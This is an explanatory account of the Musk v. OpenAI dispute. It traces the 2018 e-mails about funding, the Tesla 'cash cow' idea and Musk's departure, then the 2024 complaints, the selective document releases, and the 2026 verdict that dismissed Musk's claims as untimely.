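### The e-mails of 31 January and 1 February

Musk's rejection of the ICO was part of a broader criticism of OpenAI's progress. At 1:20 p.m. on 31 January, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher then working at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Forty-two minutes later, Musk wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

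In its December 2024 post, OpenAI reproduced this e-mail under a heading about Musk predicting failure "unless we merged into Tesla", but Musk did not mention a merger in it. He wrote that he could think of only two paths, "a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla AI", and that perhaps both could happen at once. He added that expanding OpenAI would take far more donations and some highly credible new directors, because the board was "very weak".

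He also told the others that he would become much more involved if they fixed things, and would otherwise "drop to near zero and publicly reduce my association". He said he was unhappy with how they had managed OpenAI and did not want people to think he had more influence there than he did.

Brockman replied that evening and proposed that OpenAI grow to 900 people by the end of 2020. He suggested six people for the board and reported that rich people were willing to donate but had a "very large appetite" for investing. He also pointed out that OpenAI did not encourage its researchers to write papers, so counting papers was a bad way to judge it.

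Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit" to keep the moral high ground. This statement helps Musk's case more than some of the journal entries his lawyers quoted, because Brockman made it directly to Musk, less than three months after concluding that he and Sutskever truly wanted a company. But Brockman promised only to try, and in the same message he told Musk that Altman was working on another way to raise money.

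Musk had meanwhile asked Karpathy for his opinion. Karpathy's reply, sent at 11:54 p.m., is the source of the phrase "cash cow". OpenAI did not name him when it published the reply in March 2024 or in its counterclaims. Court exhibits released later in 2024 show that Karpathy sent the message to Musk on 31 January 2018 and that Musk forwarded it to Sutskever and Brockman at 3:52 the next morning.

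Karpathy argued that OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete with Google while relying on donations. DeepMind alone had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs. If OpenAI could not keep up but kept publishing its research, Google could copy the results, and OpenAI might make things worse. Becoming a for-profit would bring in investors, but they might push OpenAI in the wrong direction, and developing a product from scratch would distract it from research.

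Karpathy's preferred option was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Tesla already had a car with an onboard computer and an internet connection. OpenAI's researchers would help it develop full self-driving in two or three years, Tesla would sell many more cars, and the revenue would pay for AI research. But OpenAI would spend those years working on a product for Tesla, which is much the same distraction he had just raised as an objection to a for-profit OpenAI. The plan would also produce the extra revenue only if the self-driving worked.

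OpenAI's counterclaims wrongly describe the Tesla plan as a "for-profit pivot", which is the alternative Karpathy argued against in his message.

Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that Karpathy was "exactly right" and that only Tesla could "hope to hold a candle to Google", though he thought even Tesla's chance of success was small. He had narrowed two paths to one in about fourteen hours, so OpenAI's heading fairly summarizes what he believed on 1 February, but not the e-mail it introduces.

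### The farewell and the conflict with Tesla

Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff at a meeting on 20 February. According to Semafor, most of them did not fully believe what he said about the conflict with Tesla. OpenAI calls his departure "noisy but relatively amicable" in its counterclaims. Gold and Delouya report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that Altman testified that Musk had "demotivated" some key researchers by ranking their accomplishments, and that morale rose when he left. Altman was defending himself against Musk at the time, and other accounts of the farewell do not mention relief.

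Musk was more candid with Zilis. By October 2025, a federal judge had unsealed a 2018 text exchange between them about his departure, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI board member Zilis releases chats with Musk* (2025). OpenAI's lawyers questioned her about such messages at trial. When he resigned, she asked whether he wanted her to stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or to start distancing herself. He chose close and friendly, then added that "we are going to actively try" to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. He expected more to follow without active recruiting. On the day he left the board, Zilis suggested that Sutskever might come to Tesla, and Musk wrote that OpenAI would have "little chance" of being a serious force if he focused on an AGI lab at Tesla.

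Musk was leaving OpenAI and planned to recruit its staff, although four months earlier he had wanted Brockman and Sutskever to promise not to do that if they left. The conflict of interest that OpenAI cited in its announcement was therefore real, whatever the staff thought of his speech.

The "potential future" conflict had also existed for months. In early 2017, while Musk was co-chair, he asked OpenAI to send a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Karpathy, Brockman, Sutskever and their colleague Scott Gray spent a good deal of time on it, and in June, eight months before the announcement, Tesla hired Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers.

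But the conflict is a weak explanation for why he left when he did, because he had stayed on the board for eight months after Karpathy's move. On 31 January he was still prepared to become much more involved in OpenAI while expanding Tesla's AI work, "perhaps both simultaneously", and he mentioned no conflict between them.

The Republic gives a different reason, based on evidence filed before the trial. It reports that Musk began to suspect that Altman and Brockman were plotting to turn OpenAI into a profit-seeking company, and that he cut ties despite Altman's reassurances. That suspicion fits his anger in September, when he said he was paying for them to create a startup, but it fits February less well. In his e-mails of 31 January and 1 February, he complained about money, management and the board but did not accuse anyone of planning to abandon the nonprofit.

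Musk never set up the AGI lab at Tesla. Luciano-Adams reports Zilis's testimony that it "was an idea on paper" and that Musk "didn't build it." Tesla's AI team kept to practical work such as Autopilot and the chips for it. Zilis's e-mail to Musk of 25 March 2018 suggests that the plan went slightly beyond an idea, since Karpathy had three candidates for Tesla in the pipeline and was drafting an announcement about a "full-stack AI lab". OpenAI says Musk tried to recruit more of its people as he left, without success. The two organizations had therefore competed for staff since 2017, but the larger potential conflict, Musk building AGI at Tesla in competition with OpenAI, did not materialize.

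OpenAI has also said that Musk put its probability of success at zero when he left. He may have, but the e-mail in which he gave that figure is dated 26 December 2018, ten months later. He wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He compared it to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX. He wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI blacked out when it published the message. The Tech Emails Files, an archive of documents from technology lawsuits, gives the name as Demis, evidently Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Musk added that he really hoped he was wrong.

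## The accounts given in Musk v. OpenAI, and the verdict

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman on 29 February 2024, six years after he left the board. He claimed that he had given money to a charity and that its leaders had deceived him. OpenAI answered that he knew about the plans for a for-profit company, wanted to control it, and left when the others refused.

Musk's departure was awkward for his case. If he left because he thought the others were betraying the charity, a jury could more easily find that he had waited too long to sue. But leaving because he expected OpenAI to fail, or because he could not control it, would not show that anyone had deceived him. That may be why he mentions the departure only briefly in his complaints.

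### The complaints

In *Complaint* (2024), filed in a San Francisco state court, Musk accused the defendants of breaking a "Founding Agreement" made in 2015. He said that he, Altman and Brockman had agreed to run the laboratory as a nonprofit for humanity's benefit and to publish its technology unless safety required otherwise. As evidence, he cited e-mails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which commits it to open-sourcing technology "when applicable".

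In Musk's version, "Mr. Brockman and others" suggested a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, Musk told them to continue as a nonprofit or leave, and they agreed to continue. He then "stepped down as a co-chair" in February 2018. He gives no reason for stepping down and doesn't mention the majority he had asked for, the company he had registered in Delaware or the Tesla proposal.

Musk stresses that he kept giving after he left, about $3.5 million in 2018 and nearly the same in 2019, because he relied on the agreement. That money was rent for OpenAI's offices, but he also lists the rent separately, as if it were in addition to his donations. He puts his total at more than $44 million, at least $6 million more than the figure he later gave under oath.

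More surprisingly, Musk did not object in this complaint to the for-profit arm that OpenAI set up in 2019. He wrote that OpenAI had initially established it to "facilitate and fund" the nonprofit's mission. He dated the breach to 2023, when OpenAI kept the design of its GPT-4 model secret. He also argued that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license. That argument was weak even then. A breach in 2023 would have left him plenty of time to sue. But he also quoted his request to Altman, after the March 2019 announcement, to "be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm", so he had known about the for-profit arm for almost five years when he sued.

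Musk withdrew this suit without explanation in June 2024, the day before a judge was due to rule on whether to dismiss it, and sued again that August (Fortune, 2024).

Musk (2024) filed a second, much harsher *Complaint* in federal court on 5 August. He made fifteen claims, starting with fraud and including racketeering, and called the nonprofit the hook for "Altman's long con". In February he had described the for-profit arm as a way to fund the mission, but he now called OpenAI's growing set of companies a "shell game".

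The complaint reduced Musk's departure to a subordinate clause in a paragraph about his donations. It did mention Tesla this time, perhaps because OpenAI had published the "cash cow" e-mail in the meantime. Musk said he had "briefly toyed" with using Tesla to solve the nonprofit's money problems while keeping it in good hands. He placed this before his September 2017 message telling the others to stay a nonprofit, but he endorsed the idea on 1 February 2018, more than four months after that message. The complaint's order makes it look as if he considered a compromise and then stood up for the charity, when he actually broke off the talks before turning to Tesla.

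He also said Altman lied when replying that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He said Altman had wanted a for-profit all along, but only with Altman himself in charge. OpenAI says much the same about Musk. Each accusation has some support, since both men wanted to be chief executive in 2017.

OpenAI's lawyers attacked the change of story. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 they wrote that the "carcass" of the Founding Agreement was now in lower case at the back of the complaint, "larded with allegations of fraud, racketeering, and false advertising". The legal scholar Calderón Gómez told the magazine that Musk would have a very strong case if he had such an agreement. He thought Musk would do better to present himself as a co-founder who had signed a binding document than as a donor.

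Musk amended the federal complaint that November and added Microsoft as a defendant. He described the coin offering as a second scheme he had stopped. He also alleged that by 11 February 2018, nine days before OpenAI announced his departure, Altman and Brockman had agreed between themselves to find a structure for selling equity. This is the closest he came to alleging that they had acted without his knowledge while he was still a director.

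OpenAI says it told Musk that same month that it was working on "a fundraising structure that does not rely on a public offering" and wanted his feedback. If so, he knew a new plan was coming, but he might not have realized that it involved a company, because the phrase does not mention equity.

### Four releases of documents

OpenAI released documents first, publishing four e-mail exchanges with its post of 5 March 2024, five days after the original suit. In them, Musk proposes the $1 billion pledge, agrees that OpenAI need not share its science, endorses using Tesla as a cash cow for OpenAI, and says in December 2018 that OpenAI needs billions a year. The post also said that Musk had demanded control, but none of the e-mails shows him asking for it.

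Musk's lawyers supplied the better evidence when they attached a much larger set of e-mails to the amended complaint in November 2024. They wanted the court to see Musk's demand that the others continue as a nonprofit, and Altman's enthusiastic reply. Both messages are in the thread that begins with "Honest Thoughts", in which Sutskever and Brockman objected that Musk could gain absolute control and also expressed doubts about Altman. OpenAI had not published those doubts in March.

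In December 2024 OpenAI responded with a timeline titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. It gave more detail about the summer of 2017, which OpenAI's first post had covered in a few sentences. It also included the Delaware company, which is hard to reconcile with an account in which only "Mr. Brockman and others" wanted a for-profit.

Musk's side quoted from Brockman's journal first, and OpenAI responded with longer extracts on 16 January 2026. It used blue for the words Musk had quoted and red for its own emphasis, so that readers could see what he had left out. OpenAI's extracts are also selections, and one has a marked gap in the middle.

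Each side chose the documents in its own releases. These documents are good evidence of what the other side wrote, but the ones left out can matter as much.

### A quotation and its context

In the filing that quotes the journal, Musk's lawyers also quoted selectively from the notes of his September 2017 call with Brockman and Sutskever. They wrote that he had insisted that year that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI later published the notes, in which Musk wants to turn the nonprofit into "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and a "B-corp or C-corp or something".

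Musk's lawyers added the word "remain", which reverses the meaning, because Musk was planning a change and wanted to make it "as quickly as possible". The quotation does accurately show that he wanted the new company to have a philanthropic purpose. In the notes, he also says he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up. His lawyers did not use this, though it supports his claim that others had suggested at least this form of company.

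OpenAI's commentary on the notes is overstated too. OpenAI says Musk agreed that it needed both a nonprofit and a for-profit, "the exact structure OpenAI has today". Today a nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation and owns a stake in it that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026. In the notes, Sutskever mentions keeping the nonprofit and adding an ordinary company, but says he finds that less appealing than a new entity bound to the mission. Musk agrees that the new entity sounds better, adding only that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". Nobody on the call suggests that the nonprofit should control the company.

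The notes show that Musk wanted a for-profit OpenAI, but not that he would have accepted the one it eventually built. It would be consistent, though perhaps not very noble, for a donor to agree to convert a charity into a company he would run but object when others did it without him.

### The ruling and the testimony

In January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial. Daily Journal's *Judge allows Elon Musk's fraud suit against OpenAI to proceed* (2026) reported that this cleared the way for a trial in late April on whether OpenAI had misled Musk about its nonprofit status. In ruling on such a motion, a judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find for the side opposing it, and reads disputed evidence in that side's favor. Brockman's journal helped Musk meet this fairly low standard. The standard probably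 also explains why the judge repeated his lawyers' reading of "philanthropic endeavor". The question of whether Musk had sued in time also went to trial.

The trial opened in Oakland on 28 April, and Musk was the first witness. According to Snappr News (2026), he described realizing in three phases that OpenAI had become a moneymaking business, the last beginning around 2022. He told the jury that he could have accepted a small for-profit arm as long as the tail did not "wag the dog".

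This account would explain why Musk did not sue in 2019. He could have tolerated a modest subsidiary then and changed his mind when Microsoft invested a reported $10 billion in 2023. But it fits badly with his plans in 2017, when the company he wanted to create would have been the dominant organization. Under cross-examination, he defended his demand for initial control by saying that the control would have been temporary, and he could not recall some of what the others said about it.

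The three phases also supported Musk's case that he had sued in time, since they meant he learned the truth in 2022. But Musk had voiced suspicions much earlier. In September 2017 he complained that he was paying for the others to create a startup, and in February 2020 he said publicly that OpenAI should be more open. Zilis, who was close to him, also sat on OpenAI's board for several years. OpenAI says she stepped down when he was preparing to launch his AI company, xAI.

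William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, told the jury that Musk had quit, predicted failure, and sued once OpenAI succeeded without him. Altman, who testified for about four hours, said that Musk had abandoned OpenAI when its funding looked uncertain and that "we were kind of left for dead." He also said he had never promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

Altman's account of Musk's loss of confidence agrees with the e-mails of January and February 2018. The phrase "left for dead" is more dramatic than OpenAI's filings, which call the departure relatively amicable, and its January 2026 post, which describes Musk encouraging the others to raise billions as he left. OpenAI has also changed its emphasis. In March 2024 it introduced the exit by saying that Musk had wanted either a merger with Tesla or full control. In January 2026 it wrote that by February 2018 he had decided OpenAI could not raise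 enough money. The two explanations are compatible, but the second does not depend on Musk losing a power struggle.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its verdict. She accepted it as the court's own the same day and dismissed Musk's claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

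Those claims were breach of charitable trust, meaning the misuse of money given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. They did not include the fraud claims that had headed the August 2024 complaint. The court dismissed the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims "as untimely" under a three-year limit, Fortune (2026) reported. A related claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed for the same reason, according to SFist (2026).

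Musk's claims were late if he knew, or should have known, of the harm before August 2021, three years before the federal complaint. The jurors answered only questions about the statute of limitations on the verdict form and did not rule on the allegations themselves, as The Decoder (2026) noted. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise, whether Musk had tried to take control, or why he left. They rejected the idea that he could not have discovered the harm until 2022. But because it was enough that he should have known earlier, the verdict does not settle what he actually believed at any point.

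The jury had to decide when Musk should have found out about the harm he alleged, and it did not find that anyone had stolen anything. Both sides have misdescribed this result. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. OpenAI says on its web page about the dispute that jurors found against Musk after "carefully weighing all the evidence over a number of weeks". They heard evidence for weeks, but they did not need to weigh most of it to answer a question about dates.

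Musk announced he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested he would struggle, DW (2026) reported. The point at which a plaintiff should have known something is largely a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a trial court's findings of fact. She said substantial evidence supported the finding in this case.

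In November 2026 OpenAI's page still did not mention an appeal, although it described the verdict as one "that the court has affirmed". Lawyers normally use "affirmed" when a higher court upholds a decision, but here it probably refers to Gonzalez Rogers's own acceptance of the verdict.

Musk's claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law also survived the trial. A week after the verdict, his lawyers were preparing for a possible second phase on those claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). In July he won an order that could lead the court to consider them, although the judge had been skeptical, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026).
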